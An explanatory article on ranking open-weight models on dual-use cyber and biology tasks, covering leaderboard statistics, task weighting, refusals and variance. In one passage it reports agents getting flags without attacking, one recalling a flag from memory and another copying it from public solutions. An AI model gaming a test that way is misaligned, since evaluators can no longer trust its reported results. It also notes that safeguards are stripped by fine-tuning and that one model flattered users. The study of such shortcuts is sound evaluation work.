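# Comparing open-weight models on dual-use tasks: the spread of capability and the limits of small leaderboards

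## What is compared, and what a ranking is used for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. "Open-weight" implies less access than "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

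A dual-use task calls for a skill that serves both legitimate work and misuse. A security tester who finds a flaw in a client's software and writes code to exploit it does much the same work as a criminal who breaks into a network. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, singled out two such fields: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The two sides of a skill are hard to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a developer can limit a model's offensive hacking by filtering its training data when the defensive skill is closely intertwined with it.

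Evaluators give several open-weight models the same dual-use tasks and publish a leaderboard, a table of models ranked by score.

### Why the strongest available model matters most

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the old version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

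Safeguards do little to change this. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus review of the evidence, notes that malicious actors can undo this training or fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) for harmful work. People who lack the expertise to do this can still misuse a model. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users then download and run.

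A person planning an attack can choose from every released open-weight model, and refusals are a weak obstacle. The capability available to them depends on the most capable model and hardly at all on the average. A new model increases that capability only if it is stronger than all the earlier ones, and its developer cannot later undo the increase. This is the main reason to compare open-weight models with one another rather than only evaluating each on its own.

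"Most capable" needs a qualification, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Someone with a single graphics card is limited to less capable models than a well-funded group can run. A comparison among models of about the same size is therefore easier to interpret than one that mixes small models with huge ones.

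The comparison is also useful to defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can host open-weight models privately, adapt them to specific tasks and rely on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. A security team that is not allowed to send its code to an outside company has good reason to ask which open-weight model finds the most bugs.

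### Three decisions and the evidence for each

People bring at least three decisions to a leaderboard, and these call for different evidence.

The first decision is whether any open-weight model has passed a danger level. In a framework written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (release the weights), a yellow zone (release them in stages, or only to vetted users) and a red zone (suspend the release). To place a model, an evaluator needs a good estimate of its capabilities and a threshold to compare that estimate with, but doesn't need to know how the model ranks against its rivals.

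The evidence on whether a model crosses a capability threshold can be narrow, as the evaluation of gpt-oss shows. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. Results exceeded the baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, so performance on it seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would designate a model as "High" capability. METR therefore asked for extra robustness checks on ProtocolQA, a sensible request that a ranking of models would not have prompted.

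For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want evaluators to estimate the most capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. They treat an ordinary test of the released model as a lower bound on that. In their scheme, the level of capability that is tolerable may also depend on how good a society's defences are.

Other decisions depend on which model is ahead. The security team wants to pick a model. An institute with the resources to run worst-case fine-tuning on only two of twenty models wants to pick the right two, and AISI made a similar choice when it selected its open-weight models as candidates to lead the field. The order is hard to establish because a full ranking of six models implies an order for each of the fifteen pairs.

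Evaluators also use comparisons to decide whether a new release adds to existing risk. Tse and colleagues call this marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. A new model adds little if it only matches tools that are cheap and available. An evaluator therefore has to compare it with the best earlier model, but doesn't have to rank the others. The answer can quickly become outdated. AISI found GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time of its testing, and in the same month Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook it in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

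If evaluators compare each release only with its predecessor, each small increase can look acceptable while the highest available capability rises substantially. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. In effect, this means also comparing models with the threshold, which seems right because the marginal comparison cannot replace the absolute one.

Only deciding who is ahead requires a full ranking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did not need one. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, compared the result with existing open and closed models, and found that it fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3.

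### How unevenly developers test

For most models, the comparison cannot be built from the developers' own reports. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) looked at 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. (A family is a set of related models from one developer, usually in several sizes.) They proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights and checked which families had received them. One family had received all four, and most had received none.

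The reviewers applied their own standard for evaluation suited to open release, so a model family that fails it may still have undergone plenty of conventional testing. But most conventional tests, according to Tse and colleagues, don't systematically measure models against existing baselines, and a comparison needs that. Reporting is another difficulty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers disclose results on chemical and biological tests, covering what a test contains, how the developer ran it and how the result informed decisions. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether 48% in one report and 44% in another come from comparable tests.

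A usable ranking tends to come from an outside evaluator who runs all the models on the same tasks. These evaluators have limited budgets, so leaderboards are based on a few hundred attempts per model.

### Tasks, attempts and error

A *task* is one problem in the test set, such as a program with a hidden flaw, and every model gets the same tasks. An *attempt* is one run of one model on one task. Unless the evaluator gives partial credit, an attempt either succeeds or fails. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore allow several attempts. The *success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A *stratum* is a group of tasks that the evaluator defines before the test, by difficulty or by subject.

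A success rate is an estimate, and an estimate misses its target by some amount. Toss a fair coin 100 times and the share of heads will rarely be exactly 50%. If many people each toss it 100 times, their results will typically miss by about 5 percentage points. That typical distance between an estimate and the true value is the *standard error*. For *n* independent attempts with a true success rate *p*, it is

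√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

which for the coin gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

A *95% confidence interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly two. For 52 heads in 100 tosses, the interval is about 42% to 62%. The 95% means that if many people tossed coins and computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, though nobody could tell from one interval alone whether it did.

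A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so five attempts at one task provide less information about the model's general skill than single attempts at five tasks. The formula for coin tosses assumes that each toss is independent, so it must be adjusted for a leaderboard, and the adjustment depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

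Suppose a teacher has a bank of 500 questions that cover a history syllabus, and draws 20 at random for the exam. Anna can answer 60% of the bank, and what she knows doesn't change from day to day. The 20 questions happen to include 14 that she can answer, so she scores 70%.

Anna's score of 14 out of 20, or 70%, measures how well she does on this exam without any error, since she would score 14 again every time she resat it. As an estimate of how well she knows the syllabus, it is ten points too high, because her true rate is 60%. An error of that size is ordinary with 20 random questions, which give a standard error of about 11 points.

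Ben also knows 60% of the bank, but different chapters, and he scores 11 out of 20, or 55%. Anna beats him by 15 points on this paper, and would do so at every resit, even though they know equal shares of the syllabus. Real pupils have good and bad days, and repeating the same paper would average those out, but it would not reveal that the gap came from the choice of questions.

Anna's 70% is her *benchmark accuracy*, the expected success rate on the questions in the test. Her 60% is her *generalized accuracy*, the expected success rate on the wider population of questions from which the test was sampled. The terms come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST. The agency's summary, *New Report*, describes the same effect in real models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science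 questions, the confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they also account for random variation in which questions were selected. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as Anna and Ben do.

NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and asks only that they state their choice. For misuse, generalized accuracy is usually more relevant, because an attacker will face whatever software the victim runs rather than the evaluator's tasks. Benchmark accuracy is the natural choice when a developer has defined its danger level as a score on one named test. It is also the safer claim when nobody knows what wider population the tasks represent.

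### A leaderboard of six models

The following leaderboard is invented. It compares six open-weight models of similar size, A to F, on 70 tasks in four strata of increasing difficulty. The number of tasks in each stratum is taken from AISI's suite of cyber tasks. Each model attempts each task 5 times, for 350 attempts per model and 2,100 in all.

| Model | Successes out of 350 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
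| A | 175 | 50.0% |
| B | 168 | 48.0% |
| C | 161 | 46.0% |
| D | 154 | 44.0% |
| E | 143 | 40.9% |
| F | 132 | 37.7% |

Over all six models together, the strata look like this:

| Stratum | Tasks | Attempts by all models | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 18 | 540 | 432 | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 750 | 375 | 50% |
| 3 | 19 | 570 | 114 | 20% |
| 4 (hardest) | 8 | 240 | 12 | 5% |

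Success rates differ much more between difficulty strata than between models. The rate falls by about 12 points from model A to model F, and by 75 points from the easiest stratum to the hardest. Model A leads model B by seven successes in 350. Nearly half of all 933 successes come from the easiest tasks. In the hardest stratum, presumably the one that matters most for a danger level, the six models combined succeeded twelve times.

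A newspaper would report this as a ranking with A in first place. Would A still lead if the evaluator reran the same 70 tasks, or used 70 others of the same kind? If B was the strongest open-weight model until A came out, do A's seven extra successes mean that the highest capability among open-weight models has increased?

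## Choosing the models, the tasks and the conditions of the test

Model A's lead on the invented leaderboard depends partly on decisions the evaluator made before the first attempt. The evaluator chose which models to compare, which tasks to set, how to weight them, what to count as a success, and under what conditions to run the models. Different weights can put B ahead of A even if the outcome of every attempt stays the same.

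### What "similar size" means

An evaluator who wants models of similar size can measure size in at least four ways:

- *Total parameters* is the count of all the numbers in the model.
- *Active parameters* is the count of those that work on any one token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The two counts differ in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel blocks (the experts) and routes each token through only a few of them. Active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes.
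- *Memory* is the total number of parameters times the bytes that each one occupies. That depends on numerical precision: two bytes in the BF16 format, one in FP8 and half a byte in FP4.
- *Cost per attempt* is the number of tokens in an attempt times their price.

Here is how three open-weight models of 2026 compare on all four:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
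| Total parameters | 744 billion | 1,600 billion | 285 billion |
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 744 GB (FP8) or 1,488 GB (BF16) | about 825 GB | about 150 GB |
| Cost of one sample attempt | $1.19 | $0.37 to $0.74 | $0.12 to $0.25 |

The parameter counts come from Z.AI's project page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* and the V4 model card by DeepSeek (2026). The memory figures are calculated from these counts and the formats in which the parameters are stored. Z.AI releases GLM-5.2 in both BF16 and FP8. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts in FP4 and most of the rest in FP8. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, including all those outside the experts, so at most 49 billion are outside the experts. Counting these at one byte each and the other 1,551 billion at half a byte each gives about 825 GB. The V4-Flash figure assumes the same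 format. Running a model takes some additional memory for the text it is processing.

In the hypothetical sample attempt, an agent (a model in a loop with tools such as a command line) reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. Of the tokens it reads, 1.8 million are repeats, which the host bills at a reduced "cached" rate. The prices for GLM-5.2 are those of Cloudflare, which hosts the model: $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million cached tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The prices for the other two models come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as of September 2026.

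V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as GLM-5.2, so a strict evaluator would put them in different size classes. Their active parameter counts are close enough for a reasonable comparison. They also need similar amounts of memory if GLM-5.2 runs in FP8, but in BF16 it needs almost twice as much as V4-Pro, despite having fewer than half the total parameters. GLM-5.2 is the most expensive of the three models, so ranking by cost puts it above V4-Pro. V4-Flash ranks lowest on all of these measures.

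Price is the least stable measure because it reflects commercial decisions. Z.AI's price list, *Pricing*, showed GLM-5 at $3.20 per million output tokens and GLM-5.1 at $4.40, though the two models are the same size. DeepSeek charges double during weekday peak hours, so the table gives a price range for its models.

The right definition depends on whose limits the comparison should reflect. Memory suits comparisons for people who run the model on their own machines, because the weights have to fit. Cost per attempt suits comparisons for people who rent access on a budget. Active parameters mostly interest people who study how efficiently developers turn computation into skill. Memory seems the best default for misuse, and we assume that models A to F on the invented leaderboard each fit into 900 GB as released.

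Matching models on size still leaves a lot uncontrolled. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 have the same total and active parameter counts, yet Z.AI reports scores of 62.0 and 81.0 for them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line. Post-training, the further training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, can produce such gaps by itself. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, notes that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so any difference in skill comes from what Z.AI did afterwards. A developer may also have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and outsiders often can't tell whether it did.

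Training data is just as hard to check. DeepSeek describes V4's initial training data as public information from the internet plus data licensed from third parties, which is too general to show whether it includes published solutions to the evaluator's tasks. The release date gives a partial clue, because a model released before the tasks cannot have trained on them. So when one model does better at the tasks than another of equal size, the comparison doesn't show why.

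### Choosing tasks and strata before the results are in

Grouping tasks by difficulty shows how hard a task each model can complete, which is what a danger threshold usually concerns. Grouping them by subject shows what each model is good at, which would help a security team that only cares about, say, web applications. A test can use both groupings, but four levels of difficulty crossed with six subjects make 24 cells, and 70 tasks leave about three in each.

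In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) built CTFTiny, a test set of 50 tasks that has both kinds of strata. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to recover a secret string, the flag. To grade difficulty, they counted how many of 12 earlier AI systems had solved each task. They rated a task hard if three or fewer had solved it and very easy if nine or more had.

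Grading tasks by how earlier systems performed on them takes little effort, and it keeps the difficulty strata independent of the new results as long as those systems are not among the models being compared. If models A to F defined the hard stratum by failing its tasks, they would score low there by construction. Evaluators can avoid this circularity by grading tasks on how long they take human experts, although tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models.

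Some subject categories in CTFTiny have too few tasks to support strong conclusions about a model's ability in that subject. The set has 16 reverse-engineering tasks but only three web tasks and two in forensics. Qwen 3, an open-weight model, solved all three web tasks but only 28% of the whole set. In binary exploitation, the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.7% against 63.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and Shao and colleagues read this as "a clear domain-specific specialization". With 11 tasks and one scored attempt at each, Gemini solved eight and Claude solved seven, and a difference of one task is not enough to establish a specialization.

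### How weights can reverse the order

An overall score is a weighted average of the stratum scores:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄,

where *p* is a model's success rate in each stratum and the weights *w* add up to 1. An evaluator who simply divides all successes by all attempts has also chosen weights, namely each stratum's share of the tasks. For the invented leaderboard those are 18, 25, 19 and 8 out of 70, or about 26%, 36%, 27% and 11%.

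Suppose the successes of models A and B were spread like this:

| Stratum | Attempts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 90 | 81 (90%) | 72 (80%) |
| 2 | 125 | 75 (60%) | 65 (52%) |
| 3 | 95 | 19 (20%) | 26 (27.4%) |
| 4 (hardest) | 40 | 0 (0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| All | 350 | 175 | 168 |

Three sets of weights then give three different pictures:

| Weights, easiest to hardest | A | B |
|---|---|---|
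| By number of tasks | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Equal (25% each) | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Tilted to hard tasks (10%, 20%, 30%, 40%) | 27.0% | 31.6% |

Model A leads by two points under the first weighting, trails by half a point under the second, and trails by more than four under the third. None of the weightings is wrong. Someone worried about serious attacks has a good case for weights that favor hard tasks, since skill at easy tasks adds little danger.

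Giving the hard tasks more weight makes the score more relevant, but also much more sensitive to a few results. Under those weights, one success in the hardest stratum adds a full point to a model's score, while one in the easiest adds about a ninth of a point. B's lead therefore depends heavily on five successes, all of which could have come from one task that B solved on every attempt.

The evaluator should therefore fix the weights before seeing results, and publish them. When several weightings are defensible, someone who has already seen the stratum scores can often find one that puts a favoured model first, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the stratum scores next to the total lets readers apply their own weights.

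The same thing happens in a much larger ranking from the Arena platform, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 of these votes on 52 models and found that the overall ranking hid very different rankings by language. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages. Part of that fall may be chance, because a ranking based on few votes is noisy. The votes also record users' preferences, not success at a task.

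They also mention Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. A leaderboard can rule this out by giving every model the same tasks the same number of times, because a model that leads in every stratum then leads overall, however the strata are weighted. This may no longer hold if the evaluator drops runs unevenly. Suppose a hosting fault destroys A's 40 attempts in the hardest stratum, all of which would have failed, and the evaluator leaves them out. A's success rate rises from 50% (175 in 350) to 56.5% (175 in 310), although A is no better. The evaluator should rerun lost attempts, or at least average within strata first.

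### Strata that separate nobody

A *floor effect* occurs when tasks are so hard that every model fails them, and a *ceiling effect* occurs when they are so easy that every model succeeds. A stratum of such tasks adds the same amount to every model's score, so it doesn't distinguish the models, and its weight shrinks the overall gaps between them. If two models differ by 10 points on the rest of the test and both are at the floor on a stratum with 40% of the weight, the overall gap is 6 points.

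Whether a set of tasks is too hard or too easy depends on when the test takes place. Shao and colleagues chose the CTFTiny tasks to be neither trivial nor prohibitively difficult, but in 2025 the set was too hard for weak open-weight models. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick solved only 22% and 8% of the tasks, all among the easier ones, while the median of the seven models tested was 40%. About a year later, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reported results for six newer models, including GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, on the same tasks with the same agent software. The median was now 86%, and the set was becoming too easy for strong open-weight models.

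To avoid both effects, an evaluator can try candidate tasks on a few models outside the comparison and keep mostly the tasks those models solve some of the time. However, tasks picked for middling difficulty are no longer a random sample of what an attacker would meet, which weakens any claim about generalized accuracy. Tasks that no model can solve don't help with ranking, but they are valuable for testing a threshold, because the first success on one shows a new capability. An evaluator who needs both a ranking and a threshold test can keep a few such tasks and report them separately from the ranking score.

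### What counts as a success

With several attempts per task, the simplest score is the *mean success rate* over all attempts, which the leaderboard of A to F uses. Another option is to credit a model with a task if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with success probability *p*, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 20% and *k* = 5 this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

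The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher mean success rate, 30% to 20%, but the first has the higher rate of solving a task at least once in five attempts, 67% to 30%, because retries only help a model whose results vary from attempt to attempt.

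The right score depends on what the attacker can do. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can try many times and will know when the exploit works. Scoring a model on whether it succeeds at least once in *k* tries suits this case well. An intruder in a live network may trigger an alarm with the first failed try, and a novice who asks a model five virology questions, or one question five times, has no easy way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The mean score suits both of these cases better.

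If an evaluator makes more attempts than *k*, there is a better estimate than putting the observed rate into the formula. Count what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains at least one success. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, that share is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*. One success in five attempts gives ten possible pairs, four of which include the success, so the estimate for two tries is 40%. The formula with *p* = 20% would give 36%, and on average it comes out too low. With only five attempts per task and *k* = 5 there is just one group, and a task that a model solved once counts the same as one it solved every time. That discards information which a small leaderboard can hardly spare.

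*Partial credit* rewards progress short of success. It is attractive when scores are near zero, because two models that solve no tasks may still have made very different amounts of progress. Shao and colleagues had a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare each run with an expert's written solution and grade it on six equally weighted qualities, including technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro got the higher grade because its work was more systematic. That ranking seems wrong for a question about misuse, since a clumsy attack that works does the victim no less harm. Credit for milestones that the evaluator lists in advance, such as gaining initial access to a system, is more closely tied to harm.

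### Successes that did not need the skill

An agent can also get a correct flag without carrying out an attack. Milner and colleagues checked for this in full execution logs, which record every command an agent issued and every response it got. The six models they tested made 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from four public test sets, about one per model on each challenge. Two AI judges from different developers labelled the steps of each run and marked where the agent first exploited the target and where the flag first appeared. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the runs labelled as genuine solves and 86.7% of those labelled as flags without a demonstrated attack.

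The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the agent executed an attack before recovering the flag. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In most of these cases (151), the flag was exposed in the environment and the agent read it. In another 17, the flag came from memory or an outside source.

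Two of the runs show how this happens. In one, V4-Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, wrote that the challenge was "well-known", and produced the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it looked up the organizers' public solution and copied the flag from it. Both began with a broken network connection, a fault in the test environment that ordinary scoring would never have revealed.

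When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%, which must be percentage points, since 27% of the flags lost their credit. The order of the models also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60 overall, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, and it ranged from 0.88 to −0.06 across the test sets.

The reshuffling may be less damaging to leaderboards than it sounds. The strict rule also excludes the verified derivations, which look like real skill. With only six models, the correlation drops sharply when a few close neighbours swap places. The models also did not differ much in how often they took shortcuts. The choice of model explained less of the variation in the corrections than expected by chance, while the choice of test set explained a good deal more. So the reshuffling is probably better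 evidence that the models were close together than that some owed their position to shortcuts.

However, the finding is serious for the absolute level of a score. A simple keyword filter on the command behind each flag could not separate supported from unsupported flags, so evaluators have to keep complete logs and read at least a sample of the successes. They can also prevent some unsupported flags by checking that every target is reachable, leaving no flag in plain view and blocking access to public solutions.

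### Equal conditions

Two people can test a model under the same name and get different results because they ran different versions of it. DeepSeek's price list shows that a request for "deepseek-v4-pro" now goes to a version numbered 0813. According to SemiAnalysis, the preview release had 1.6 trillion parameters and the model card for 0813 lists 1.7 trillion. If an evaluator tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's service in May and a rival model in September, the V4-Pro result would describe a version that the service had since replaced. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models, but not with closed ones, by downloading one version, keeping the file and running every attempt on it.

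If an outside company hosts a model, the evaluator should record the company's name and the numerical precision at which the model runs. A host may serve a compressed copy to save memory, and compression can reduce accuracy. All models should run either on the same host or on the evaluator's own machines.

Reasoning settings are harder to equalize. GLM-5.2 can reason at a "high" or "max" level before it answers, and max is the default. DeepSeek's V4 models can answer without reasoning, or reason at a high or maximum level. The two developers' "high" settings may not produce the same amount of reasoning. When testing for misuse, it makes sense to run each model at its strongest setting, as a determined attacker would, and to report how many tokens it used.

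The agent software raises a similar problem. Milner and colleagues gave all six models the same program, D-CIPHER, in which one copy of a model plans and others carry out the steps. Sharing a program can still be unfair, because a program designed to suit one model can hold another back. Tuning the software separately for each model would remove that handicap but favor whichever model got the most tuning. On a small budget, running every model in the same widely used program is more defensible, as long as the claims are limited to how the models perform in that program.

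The same token limit affects models unequally. Suppose the cap is 100,000 output tokens per attempt and a task takes 30 steps. A model that writes 2,000 tokens per step has room for 50 steps, but one that writes 5,000 must stop after 20 and fails even if it was doing well. A spending cap has the same effect and also makes results depend on prices. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3. At the September prices, $3 buys about 680,000 output tokens from GLM-5.2, compared with about 760,000 from V4-Pro at peak times and 1.5 million off-peak. Real attackers have budgets too, so some cap is realistic. The evaluator should choose one that matches a plausible attacker and report how many attempts ended at the cap. If a model ran out of tokens in a third of its attempts, its score is mostly a lower bound.

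It is easy to overestimate the effect of such settings from single runs. Shao and colleagues varied three settings for Claude 4 Sonnet: the randomness of its word choice, the range of words it could choose from, and the maximum length of a response. In all three sweeps, the best result was 38 solves out of 50, at the default configuration. Because the sweeps share that configuration, one lucky run could have produced all three peaks. GPT-4.1's drop from 20 solves to 10 when they doubled the maximum length is harder to attribute to luck.

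Testers also have to choose how to word each task. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation rests on some theory of what capability is. They tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight sets of short questions, such as which of two words has more letters. They asked each question 20 times in its original wording and once in each of 20 rewordings, then compared the average scores. For multiple-choice questions, they also varied the order of the options.

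Results with the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On a rhyming test, one Llama model did better with the new wordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model did worse. Rewording also changed some ranks. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7-billion-parameter one and the 1-billion Gemma beat the 4-billion one with the original wording, but the larger model led in both pairs after rewording.

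A shift of 15 points would exceed the whole distance between models A and F. It would be rash to expect one that large here, because these were small models answering one-line questions. An agent that spends an hour on a program gets most of its information from the program and may depend less on the wording of the instructions. But a test with one wording can't rule it out. An evaluator who makes five attempts per task can use a different wording for each attempt, with the same five for every model, without using more tokens. Jo and Wilson also propose that evaluators publish a card listing which conditions they held fixed and which they averaged over, which would cover most of the choices in this section.

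### Refusals

A model can fail a dual-use task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses. If the evaluator records both as failures, a capable model that often refuses will appear weak. This is a serious error for open-weight models, since refusals offer little lasting protection once the weights are public.

Suppose that 56 of model D's 350 attempts ended in a refusal. Its 154 successes are 44% of all attempts, which puts it in fourth place. They are 52.4% of the 294 attempts it did not refuse, which would put it first if the other models never refused. But models presumably refuse the most alarming tasks most often, and if those are also the hardest, leaving them out inflates D's success rate, just as dropping failed runs would. The data show only that D's rate without refusals would be between 44%, if it failed all 56 refused attempts, and 60%, if it succeeded in all of them.

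Each attempt needs one of at least three labels (success, failure or refusal), and the evaluator has to write the rules for assigning them in advance. Borderline cases are common. For example, a model may agree to help and then give a vague answer, or do half the work and stop with a warning. Refusals should count as failures if the test is meant to measure what the model does as released. If it is meant to measure what capability the release makes available, refusals are missing data, and a model with many of them has no definite place in the ranking until the evaluator can test it on tasks it will attempt.

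## How much of the variance lies between models and how much between tasks

The 2,100 results on the invented leaderboard vary partly because some models are better than others. They also vary because some tasks are harder than others, each model has tasks that happen to suit it, and a model can fail on a task that it solved a minute earlier. An *analysis of variance* measures how far the results lie from their average and divides the total among these sources.

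### Splitting the total

Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. With 933 successes in 2,100 attempts, the average result is 0.444. Each success lies 0.556 above that average and each failure 0.444 below it. Squaring these distances and adding them up gives the total *sum of squares*:

933 × 0.556² + 1,167 × 0.444² = 518.5.

To find how much of this comes from the strata, replace every result with the success rate of its stratum and repeat the sum:

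540 × (0.80 − 0.444)² + 750 × (0.50 − 0.444)² + 570 × (0.20 − 0.444)² + 240 × (0.05 − 0.444)² = 142.0.

The same step for the models uses the distance of each model's success rate from 0.444, and each rate stands for 350 attempts:

350 × (0.0557² + 0.0357² + 0.0157² + 0.0043² + 0.0357² + 0.0671²) = 3.65.

Both figures follow from the score tables. The remaining 373 or so does not divide any further on that information, because the tables don't show how often each model solved each task. The split of this remainder is therefore an assumption, made up for the example like the scores themselves. It has three parts:

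- *Tasks within strata* (99.6): some tasks are harder for every model than others in the same stratum.
- *Model-by-task interaction* (172.5): models differ in which tasks they solve, beyond their difference in average success.
- *Repeated attempts* (100.8): the same model gets different results on the same task.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
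| Strata | 142.0 | 27.4% | 3 | 47.3 |
| Tasks within strata | 99.6 | 19.2% | 66 | 1.509 |
| Models | 3.65 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.73 |
| Model-by-task interaction | 172.5 | 33.3% | 345 | 0.50 |
| Repeated attempts | 100.8 | 19.4% | 1,680 | 0.06 |
| Total | 518.5 | 100% | 2,099 | |

The sum for repeated attempts, 100.8, implies that between 84 and 126 of the 420 model-task pairs (six models on 70 tasks, with five attempts per pair) had mixed results. A pair adds nothing to the sum if the model succeeded every time or never, 0.8 if one attempt differed from the other four, and 1.2 if the split was two to three. In the remaining 70 to 80% of pairs, a single attempt would have given the evaluator the same result as five.

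### From sums of squares to variance components

A sum of squares grows with the number of things compared, even if only chance separates them. The table therefore lists *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent comparisons behind each sum. Six models have five, because any five of their deviations from the average determine the sixth. Seventy tasks in four strata have 66, the interaction has 5 × 69 = 345, and 420 pairs with four degrees of freedom each have 1,680. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives the *mean square*.

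Mean squares still mix sources. If all six models were equally good, their scores would differ anyway, since some would be luckier with the tasks and with their attempts. On average, the mean squares contain the following, where *V* stands for the variance that one source contributes by itself, its *variance component*:

- attempts: *V*(attempts)
- interaction: *V*(attempts) + 5 *V*(interaction)
- tasks: *V*(attempts) + 5 *V*(interaction) + 30 *V*(tasks)
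- models: *V*(attempts) + 5 *V*(interaction) + 350 *V*(models)

The multipliers are the numbers of attempts behind each average: 5 for a pair, 30 for a task and 350 for a model. Starting at the top of the list, an evaluator can solve for one component at a time:

- *V*(attempts) = 0.06
- *V*(interaction) = (0.50 − 0.06) / 5 = 0.088
- *V*(tasks) = (1.509 − 0.50) / 30 = 0.0336
- *V*(models) = (0.73 − 0.50) / 350 = 0.00066

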